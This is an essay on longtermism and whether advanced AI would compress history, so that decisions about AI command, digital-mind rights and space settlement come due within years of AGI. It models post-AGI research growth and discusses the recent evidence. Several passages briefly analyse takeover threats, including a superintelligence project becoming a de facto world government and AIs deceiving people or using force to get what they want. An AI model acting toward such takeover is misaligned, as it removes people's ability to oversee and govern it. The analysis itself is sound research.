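# Compressed history after AGI: would early and late turning points fall in one period?

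## What does it mean for early and late turning points to fall in one period?

Longtermism is the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long-run future. Longtermists disagree about when to act. Some hold that the present is unusually important and that money and labour should be spent now; others expect a more decisive time later and would rather save for it. Both sides have mostly assumed that this later time is centuries or millennia away. But advanced AI that does research could speed up technological and political change so much that decisions once expected in the distant future (the constitution of a world government, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of other solar systems) would have to be made within months or a few years of its arrival.

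### Parfit's hinge and MacAskill's measure

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea of a decisive period its present form. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) he called those centuries the hinge of history. He reasoned that the world had never changed so fast, that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings, and that descendants who survived the danger could spread across the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he spoke of "now" rather than centuries. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among those who have since endorsed the idea.

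As the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill pointed out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), Parfit asserted all this in print without arguing for it. Words like "important" and "critical" also leave the claim vague, so MacAskill defined the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one unit of resources does when spent directly at that time rather than invested. To make this more precise, he used a model of charitable giving by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the good a donor does at time t is roughly h(t) × u(x), where x is the amount spent, u is a curve that flattens as x grows, showing how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and h(t) is influentialness, a scale factor for the opportunities at that time.

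Influentialness depends on what people understand. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, since the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good. Influentialness also varies from person to person. A farmer in the Central African Republic who cannot reach the great opportunities of the present gains nothing from living at the same time as them. Both points apply more strongly with AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all the cognitive work humans can do, including research. A fast-moving year after its arrival, however pivotal, might be highly influential for people with good AI advisers and hardly influential for anyone without them.

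MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He argues that trillions of people may be yet to come, and that later generations will probably know more than we do about science and morality. But he sets out two views on which the most influential time would be now or soon.

The time-of-perils view takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, that synthetic biology may soon add pathogens that could kill everyone, and that the risk will fall within a few centuries, when people either become wise enough to handle their technology or spread to other planets. MacAskill adds the conditions that the danger is greater now than later and that people can reduce it. If the danger rises, the later time matters more, and if it stays high forever, there is not much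 future to protect.

On the value lock-in view, some technology will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. More generally, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. MacAskill associates the value lock-in view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think the technology will be AI smarter than humans. In this scenario, the AI improves itself, perhaps overtakes all of humanity combined in days or weeks, and then its goals, or those of whoever controls it, determine what happens to every resource within reach.

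In this pure form, the lock-in view allows only one hinge. MacAskill sketches it as a graph of influentialness over a million years with a single spike at the present. If the first event decides everything, no later decisions remain for AI to bring forward. The time of perils, by contrast, runs from the first nuclear weapons to the settlement of space, and several separate decisions could fall within it. Compression means more technological and political change per calendar year, so that events once expected centuries apart fall close together. It presupposes something like the time of perils view, because it requires at least two hinges.

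### Early and late hinges

A hinge is a time when decisions have unusually large and lasting effects on the long-run future. The early hinge is the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) and the decisions about how to build it and who controls it. A late hinge is a decisive moment after transformative AI arrives.

Before the current excitement about AI, MacAskill (2019) listed several possible late hinges in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*: a final world war that leaves one global culture, the victory of one religion over its rivals, the founding of a world government whose constitution constrains everything after it, and the first settlement of other solar systems and, later, other galaxies. He thought nations and companies might buy other solar systems at auction, much as the United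 States bought Alaska, or might race lawlessly or fight for them. If most buyers cared little about distant returns, longtermists could acquire enormous influence cheaply.

Someone who expects a moment like that has a reason to wait for it. Patient longtermism is the view that people who care about the long-run future should mostly invest now and spend at a later, more influential time. Urgent longtermism is the view that they should mostly spend and act now, because the present is unusually influential. Investing here covers more than money, as MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists.

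MacAskill wrote that there is a case for saving whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away. The case reverses only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after we die. He also did not expect humanity to settle space soon. Economic growth at the frontier shows signs of slowing, and he thought humanity might stay mostly Earthbound for thousands or tens of thousands of years. On those assumptions, the early and late turning points are so far apart that preparing for one is clearly different from preparing for the other.

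### Two clocks

Centuries and millennia are the obvious units for such a gap, but commenters on MacAskill's 2019 post proposed others. Ord objected to the way MacAskill had set the starting probability that ours is the decisive century. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so on the simplest version of Ord's rule, the chance that a pivotal event first happens in the next one is about 1 in 2,000 before any other evidence, or 1 in 4,000 on the version he preferred. But he thought time should be measured in human lifetimes rather than seconds. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the next century makes up roughly a twentieth of human history. The chance then rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on his preferred version. MacAskill replied that figures of this kind depend heavily on where one starts counting, which is a fair objection to the 1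 in 20 but doesn't show that calendar time is the natural unit.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits with shaping his thinking on the subject, suggested in the same thread that the chance of lock-in should be spread over eras "more by technological levels than calendar years". Another commenter came even closer to the idea of compression, arguing that growth has sped up by three or four orders of magnitude over human history, and that one more tenfold acceleration would fit more growth into one century than in all of history so far. Periods of fast growth also seem to hold more economic and technological milestones, even when they are shorter.

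These remarks concern growth and population, but AI also makes it useful to consider subjective time, which is time measured by the amount of thinking done. Suppose, for illustration, that after AGI the world's AI systems do as much thinking in one year as humanity would otherwise have done in a hundred. A constitutional settlement two years after AGI would then be two centuries away in subjective time. The early and late turning points would fall in one period by the calendar but be as far apart as ever in subjective time. Human sleep, terms of office and childhood would still take as many calendar years as before. Light would also travel no faster, and the nearest other solar system is four light-years away, so compression could bring forward the decision about who may settle it but not the arrival.

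The usual account of how history could be compressed begins with an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability driven largely by AI doing AI research. That would set off a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, and perhaps an industrial explosion, in which an industrial base builds more of itself without human labour. Karnofsky's "most important century" series, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a related mechanism. He thinks expansion through the galaxy is likely eventually, and that the ability to copy human minds could raise productivity enough to make it happen soon. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources beyond Earth, and digital beings worthy of moral consideration, among the challenges that an intelligence explosion would bring. These are late turning points, though Forethought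 doesn't use that term, and it wants people to start preparing for them today.

### Three claims that can come apart

Even if early and late turning points fall in one period, it takes separate arguments to show that everything decisive happens at once, that saving is therefore useless, and that people will be bystanders. Nobody in the 2019 thread combined these three claims, but it is easy to do so.

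- Timing: late hinges come due within months or a few years of transformative AI.
- Practice: acting now and saving for later then amount to the same thing.
- Participation: unaided humans no longer take part in the decisions.

An unaided human is a person who decides without AI advice or brain enhancement. The participation claim is therefore weaker than a prediction that machines seize power. It would be true even if citizens voted on everything, as long as they always consulted an AI before voting.

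The early and late turning points could fall within months of each other even if saving money for the late one was very useful and people made the decisions without AI help. Suppose AGI arrives ten years from now, and four months later governments open a conference to divide up the solar system. They distrust the new systems and bar them from the building and the delegations, so the delegates bargain and vote as they always have. A foundation that has saved its money for those ten years pays for lawyers for the poorer states, which it could not usefully have done before anyone knew what the conference would be about. Four months is short but not absurd. The Philadelphia Convention, which is on MacAskill's list of past hinges, drafted the American constitution in slightly less time.

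The claim about participation can also hold without compression. AI could change the economy at the pace of earlier technologies while officials rely on its advice a little more each decade, until none of them decides anything without it. If the ownership of other solar systems then comes up three hundred years after AGI, no unaided human will take part in the decision, but history will not have been compressed, and a patient fund will have had three centuries to grow.

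If the late turning point were five centuries away and ordinary people would decide it, but wars and confiscation wiped out every fund before then, a generation could pass on only its own survival and a habit of decent government. Urgent longtermists, who want results now, and patient ones, who want to equip their successors, would then do the same work. One commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post saw this overlap as a difficulty in the concept itself, and called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", where "punting" meant leaving decisions to later generations.

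The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) raised the same objection to MacAskill's definition in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. He could find no clear line between direct spending and investment. The natural way to draw one is to define investment as using resources for the sake of a good outcome in the distant future, but then everything a longtermist does is investment, and there is no choice to make between the two. On that definition, the practice claim is trivially true whatever happens with AI. To have any content, it must mean that holding back resources (money, trained people, political credit) for use at the late hinge makes no real difference to the good they do.

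Compression moves the late turning point close to the early one, but it does not bring either close to today. If AGI is ten years off, a donor still has ten years to choose between spending and waiting.

### Why the unit matters

In a 2019 post, MacAskill measured the hinge in centuries. He guessed that many longtermists he knew would put the probability that this century is the most influential ever above 30 per cent. If the late hinges lie a thousand years away, such a person is clearly thinking of the arrival of AI or another danger of the next few decades. If the late hinges also fall in this century, the same 30 per cent could rest almost entirely on how developers build AGI, or almost entirely on the constitution that somebody writes three years later. Two people could then give the same probability that this century is the hinge while one funds technical safety research and the other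 funds work on the legal standing of digital minds, and neither could use their shared estimate to persuade the other.

Measuring in lifetimes, as MacAskill does in the later paper, is no more precise for this purpose. He asks whether our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after we die. If both turning points fall within one lifetime, the answer may well be yes, but that doesn't settle whether to spend before or after AGI. Mogensen argues that a decision about spending should compare us with people who exist now or will exist later, not with the dead. On a compressed timeline, those later people are mostly ourselves, a few years older and possibly much better advised. To decide when to spend, a donor would need to compare spending a unit of resources before developers settle the design of AGI with spending the same unit when bargaining over a constitution begins.

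## How fast could history move once AI does the research?

The gap between the early and late turning points depends mostly on how fast technology advances after AGI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in March 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after it matches human researchers. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and thirty new states write constitutions within a year as the European empires dissolve.

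### From AI research to parity and beyond

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with AI research effort, measured as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Two trends drive its growth. AI companies have been increasing the hardware they use to run models about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, or word fragments, with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year.

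The claim that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort comes from dividing one growth rate by the other. AI effort grows 25-fold, an increase of 2,400 per cent, while human effort grows by 4 per cent. Because the figure compares growth rates, it could be true even if AI still did very little of the world's research.

Even very fast growth in AI research effort adds little to the total until parity, the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come within one. They rely largely on benchmark results, though they admit that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with quick feedback. Real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish.

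They then describe two versions of the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have already stopped the growth of training runs, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. In the aggressive one, parity comes early, hardware keeps growing, and AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research.

| Growth in the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
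| Training compute | none | 1,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Inference compute | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort (the product) | 10 million-fold (10^7) | 100 trillion-fold (10^14) |

Research effort therefore grows about fivefold a year in the first scenario and 25-fold in the second. A later passage in the paper puts the conservative figure at ten billion, but multiplying the rows gives ten million, which is the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use to calculate the effect on technology.

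### How much research a century contains

Ten million times the effort won't produce ten million times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from the economics of growth, which allows for two kinds of diminishing returns:

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent β captures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ captures how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ = 1, there is no duplication, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast.

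Moving everything that involves A to one side and adding up over time gives

(A₁^β − A₀^β) / β = δ × (the total of R^λ over the period)

where A₀ and A₁ are the levels of technology at the start and the end. For a given start and end, the left side is a fixed number. A world that makes the journey in ten years therefore needs the same total of R^λ as a world that takes a hundred, and β drops out of the comparison. Ideas may well get harder to find, but they do so equally in both worlds.

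Suppose that without AI, research effort would have kept growing at 4 per cent a year. At λ = 1, the next century would then contain about 1,340 years' worth of research at today's rate. Fitting all of it into a decade would require average effort to be 134 times today's. If effort grew at a constant rate from today's level, it would have to end the decade about 900 times higher. At λ = 0.5, duplication wastes so much work that effort would have to rise about 27,000-fold. The last two columns of the table show how many years of ordinary progress each of the two scenarios would fit into the decade.

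| λ | Steady rise needed for a century in a decade | Years of progress from a 10^7-fold rise | Years of progress from a 10^14-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900-fold | 310 | 700 |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 280 | 660 |
| 0.5 | 27,000-fold | 220 | 590 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a rise of 600-fold or more would be enough, which is lower than anything in the table. Their figure is lower because they imagine, in their footnotes, that research effort jumps 21.5-fold overnight, which at λ = 0.75 makes progress ten times faster at once. Effort then grows by 40 per cent a year, ten times the ordinary rate, and ends the decade at about 620 times its original level. With steady growth and no jump, the early years contribute little progress, so effort has to rise further by the end to make up for it.

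Compounding accounts for the rest of the gap. Ten years of growth at 40 per cent multiply effort by 29, while a hundred years at 4 per cent multiply it by 50. After correcting for this, even the path with the overnight jump ends about 1,100-fold higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the jump makes the result look too favourable, and they estimate that the true requirement is about one doubling a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. The formula implies that this would produce about 80 years of progress.

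The sceptic's argument still fails, because the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement at λ = 0.75 by a factor of several thousand. But this surplus adds fewer years of progress than its size suggests, because each further century of ordinary progress would have used many times more research than the one before. Squaring the growth in effort, from 10^7 to 10^14, therefore only a little more than doubles the years gained.

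The model's main evidence is that many industries have needed ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. The EA Forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that the same data fit a competing explanation, in which entrepreneurs drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and move on to a new one. In that case, ideas could run short within each product line but not across the economy.

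### Experiments, equipment and factories

Research takes more than thinking. A chemist with a hypothesis still needs a laboratory, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics stalled. AI researchers could also learn more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative experiments. Investors would also have a strong reason to pay for more laboratories.

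To allow for physical limits, they raise the required growth in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but the formula suggests that this is too little. In a footnote, they assume that thinking makes up 70 per cent of research, roughly labour's share of research spending in the United States, and that equipment and physical work make up the rest. With that split, if the stock of equipment didn't grow, AI effort would have to grow about 80,000-fold to deliver a century of progress in a decade. Growth in the conservative scenario still easily exceeds this, and would produce about 170 years' worth of progress.

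That calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though it takes more and more thinking to do so. Another footnote, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Philip Trammell, drops the assumption. As AI researchers multiply, they finish the tasks that many can do in parallel and are left with experiments that have to be done one after another. Ten million times the effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold speed-up. Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, when effort peaks. Averaged over ten years of steady growth, the speed-up would be about sevenfold, so the decade would hold around 70 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. This is the most damaging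 objection to the headline figure, but even 70 years of progress in ten would be extreme compression.

Equipment need not stay frozen either. In an industrial explosion, human labour would no longer limit the number of machines worth having. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, because people would have to build the first good robots, though AI systems could design the machines and direct the work. They then offer two rough estimates of the pace:

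- A modern factory takes one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. If automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are busy doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years.
- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Working around the clock in place of people on $50,000 a year, it might do $250,000 worth of work annually, for perhaps $25,000 in running costs. It would pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could then buy another.

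Over a decade, the slower estimate, with industry doubling every two and a half years, gives 16-fold growth, while the faster one, with doubling every six months, gives about a million-fold. The robot calculation also values each machine at today's wages, which would fall as robots took over the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this by limiting the calculation to the period before the market is saturated. The factory estimate is the safer guide to the first few years, and it implies that heavy industry would lag well behind anything that needs only software.

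Economists who have modelled full automation regard this physical stage as the more reliable source of rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek review the field's models and find that automating production would dramatically raise growth across them. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

### The software feedback loop

The aggressive scenario depends on a software feedback loop. AI systems find better algorithms and training data, which are used to build better AI systems, and those systems find further improvements, all on the same chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, treat this as the classic form of an intelligence explosion.

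Such a loop can slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that photocopiers sped up all kinds of research, including research on photocopiers, without making photocopiers improve faster and faster. The first AI researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, and those successors might improve the next generation only 1.5-fold. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. Past data on several kinds of software suggest that it usually does, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. They also see plenty of room for improvement, since today's language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood.

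Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two further obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They think developers could find ways around both, so the loop could still produce faster and faster progress.

A harder problem is that algorithmic progress may depend on hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only until the hardware available for training becomes the limit, and then AI capability stalls. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs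 because runs kept getting larger.

The extreme case would also weaken the conservative scenario, which assumes no growth in training compute but a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms. Without that gain, only the 1,000-fold growth in inference compute remains. With λ at 0.75, the formula then gives about 80 years of progress in the decade, or about 45 if laboratories and equipment did not grow either. Even the lower figure would still mean compressed history, though well short of a century's progress in the decade.

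### What would turn a decade into months

A century of progress in a decade is an average, and the pace would rise as AI effort grew. In the conservative scenario, the formula gives about five and a half years for the first century's worth of progress after parity and two and a half years for the second. In the aggressive scenario, it gives three years for the first and about fifteen months for the second. A century of technological progress within months would require a much more abrupt start.

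A strong software feedback loop is the most likely source of such a compressed period. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The estimates also cover only AI progress, which would still have to lead to progress in fields such as medicine or rocketry.

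Their illustration starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. After a million-fold gain in software, there might be 30 million systems well beyond human ability, each thinking 120 times faster than a person. At that speed, a calendar month would amount to ten years of subjective time for each system.

Even without their greater ability, the 30 million would do the thinking of 3.6 billion people, about 360 times the number of human researchers in the world today (roughly ten million). If they all worked on general technology for a year, the formula (with λ at 0.75) gives about 40 years of ordinary progress, or 17 if the stock of equipment didn't grow. Fitting a century into that year would require average effort about 5,500 times today's. Superior ability would have to make up the difference, and nobody knows how much ability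 beyond the human range is worth in research.

Changes that need only software, such as a vast increase in the number of digital minds, could therefore plausibly take months. A few years is a more reasonable guess for changes that need new factories or spacecraft, even if the software loop is strong. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a faster result by combining loops. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI, automates all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Higher output pays for more research, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result suggests that, under those assumptions, some limit outside the model would have to stop the acceleration.

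### Slow adoption

A technology can exist for decades before it changes much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can make full use of it. So far, evidence from businesses supports this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. For the next three, they expected an average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent.

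MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that once an industrial explosion was possible, slow permits and cautious officials would put a country at a very large economic and military disadvantage. If even one country waived its rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon contain most of the world's industry. This reply applies only once the robots exist, and it assumes that the country can get the chips, minerals and energy it needs.

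Slow adoption would also delay early decisions less than it would delay economic growth. Raising the productivity of a whole economy means changing millions of workplaces, but a dispute over the legal status of digital minds could begin once one company ran enough of them. A dispute over another solar system could begin once one government could credibly launch a probe. These disputes might arise while most people's jobs still look much as they do now.

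Adoption matters more if AI becomes very good at a narrow range of work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. The first kind could improve quickly because computers can check the results, as they can in much of mathematics and programming, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Society might then face decisions about digital minds years before decisions that depend on biology or heavy industry. Politics can also slow progress without any deliberate plan to do so. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

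### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI already does a good deal of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from that account showing that each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

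Figures like these show heavy use of AI, but a lab can produce eight times as much code without making discoveries any faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how strong the effect would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

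(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

They estimate the first quantity by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get about 6.5, meaning that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The second quantity must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would need to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

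There is almost no direct evidence on that number, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. The engineers would have needed to be more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

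Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be strengthening. They think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and that faster engineering raises research effort less than proportionally, because research also needs computing power. Both suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. In one estimate they list, by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, Ho's estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the engineers' 9 per cent would exceed. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

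A more direct test partly supported the sceptics. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on one of the latest records. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, most of it on ideas that failed.

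Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. If that is right, AI help brings a burst of easy improvements, then progress returns to its old pace until a more capable model can find harder improvements. The speedrun is a hard test, though, because people had already been improving it for a long time. An AI system might find more in newer areas, such as the design of training environments.

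Forecasters differ widely about what comes next. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a system could build its successor unaided but no faster than Anthropic's staff. The event Clark forecast would then have happened without the growth of effective compute tripling.

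## Which later decisions would come due, and in what order?

After AGI, governments and companies could soon face three large decisions: who commands advanced AI and under what constitution, what rights digital minds have, and who may use the solar system and the stars beyond. Each decision becomes possible once the technology and institutions for it exist. Events force it once further delay would hand the outcome to somebody by default. People settle it when they adopt a rule and others follow it. These three stages can come in any order. In 2015, for example, Congress gave American citizens ownership of whatever they extract from asteroids, long before any company could mine one.

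### Who commands advanced AI

A company could adopt rules for the control of advanced AI today, and governments could sign a treaty about it before the system exists. These decisions come due when a developer trains an AI so powerful that it matters whom it obeys. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed both to uphold the American constitution and to follow the president's orders. Its developer has to decide whether the AI should refuse an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it needs to be first, because a system without an explicit rule will still either obey or refuse.

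The same problem arises in armies and civil services. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might desert him. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only him, he would not need their loyalty. A few lines about who may give those systems orders would then matter more than most of the country's written constitution.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If software improves fast enough, the company or country that builds superintelligence might turn into something like a world government without anyone planning it. Its governing board would probably decide cases where the AI's written principles were unclear, and could change those principles. Superintelligent labour might soon make up more than 99 per cent of the economy. The board could give power back, for instance by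 publishing the model or handing it to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. On this account, events would force the decision about who holds power and settle it at the same time, in favour of whoever is in charge.

The step from controlling an AI to controlling the world is weak because it requires a single project to be well ahead. If several companies in two or three countries had similar systems, no company's board could dictate to the rest. Governments can also take over companies on their own territory. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all hold important parts of the chip supply chain, and new chip factories take years to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose it once the leading country could make everything itself, so their best time to bargain over a constitution is before the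 industrial explosion.

A formal world constitution would take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a global government might come about. One country or coalition could outgrow all the others combined and rule in practice, or the major powers could agree to stronger common institutions to manage rapid change and avoid a race. The second route could be slow even if everyone wanted it. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. In the conservative scenario, a similar nine-year delay would span more than two centuries' worth of ordinary progress, so interim rules would govern most of the period in which the other decisions came up.

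### Rights for minds that can be copied

Digital rights would come up one kind at a time, probably starting with contract and property rights. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill predicts that AI systems will soon receive some rights simply because it is useful for business, as it is with corporations. Suppose an AI agent orders a million dollars' worth of computing time and doesn't pay. A court would have to decide who owes the money, even if the legislature had passed no laws about AI, and whatever the judge thought about machine consciousness. The court could hold the agent's owner liable without granting the agent any rights.

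Nothing comparable forces a decision about the welfare of digital minds. Lawmakers could already regulate which digital minds companies may create and how they treat them, but if lawmakers do nothing, the minds remain property. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether those AIs are conscious. They think commercial pressures would make it even harder to tell. Companies will build companions and assistants that act as though they have feelings, because customers will want them. Developers will also find it convenient to train AIs to say that they have no feelings, or that they enjoy serving people. Human groups have often won rights by protesting, but digital minds might be unable to do this if their makers had decided in advance what they would complain about.

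Industry habits can then settle the matter. Breeders have produced chickens that grow about four times faster than those of the 1950s, and farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion a year. The number of AI workers could grow much faster than that industry did. If it grew 25-fold a year, as current trends would allow, a practice that affected one million digital minds would affect 625 million two years later, and many more businesses would depend on it.

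Some human rights would also need redesigning. A right to leave a bad job does little for a digital worker if the employer can restore yesterday's copy and start again. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a ban on reloading copies that have objected to being reloaded. They are wary of granting AIs too many rights, because AIs with more freedom might find it easier to take over. But an AI that can own property and make contracts has less reason to deceive people or use force to get what it wants.

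Voting is the hardest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If a country with 50 million human voters gave the vote to 100,000 digital citizens, and their number doubled every month, digital voters would outnumber human ones after nine months, well within a normal parliamentary term. A shortage of chips would not necessarily prevent this, because the same hardware could run twice as many instances at half the speed, and each would still have a full vote.

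Other ways of counting have problems of their own:

- All copies of one original could share a vote. But copies that have lived apart for a year may disagree, and a company could get round the rule by training many slightly different originals.
- Votes could depend on computing power, which would give elections to whoever owned the most chips.
- A constitution could reserve a fixed share of seats for digital minds. This makes copying pointless, but somebody still has to choose the share, and digital minds would have to accept it however numerous they became.

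Even a perfect count would leave a more basic problem. A company that creates a voter can choose what the voter wants.

Contract cases involving digital minds could come up within months of AGI, while their right to vote might not be decided until the founders of a new constitution had to say who its citizens were. A state could refuse them the vote for a long time, just as early democracies excluded most adults, but this would become harder if digital minds did most of the work, owned property and had a good claim to moral standing.

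### The energy needed to reach other stars

The date at which expansion becomes possible depends heavily on energy, which makes it easier to estimate. The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass m to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed, γ is about 7.1, so a 1 kg probe needs about 5.5 × 10^17 joules. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, humanity uses energy at about 0.01 per cent of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth, which comes to roughly 1.7 × 10^13 watts. One probe would therefore take about nine hours of the whole world's energy.

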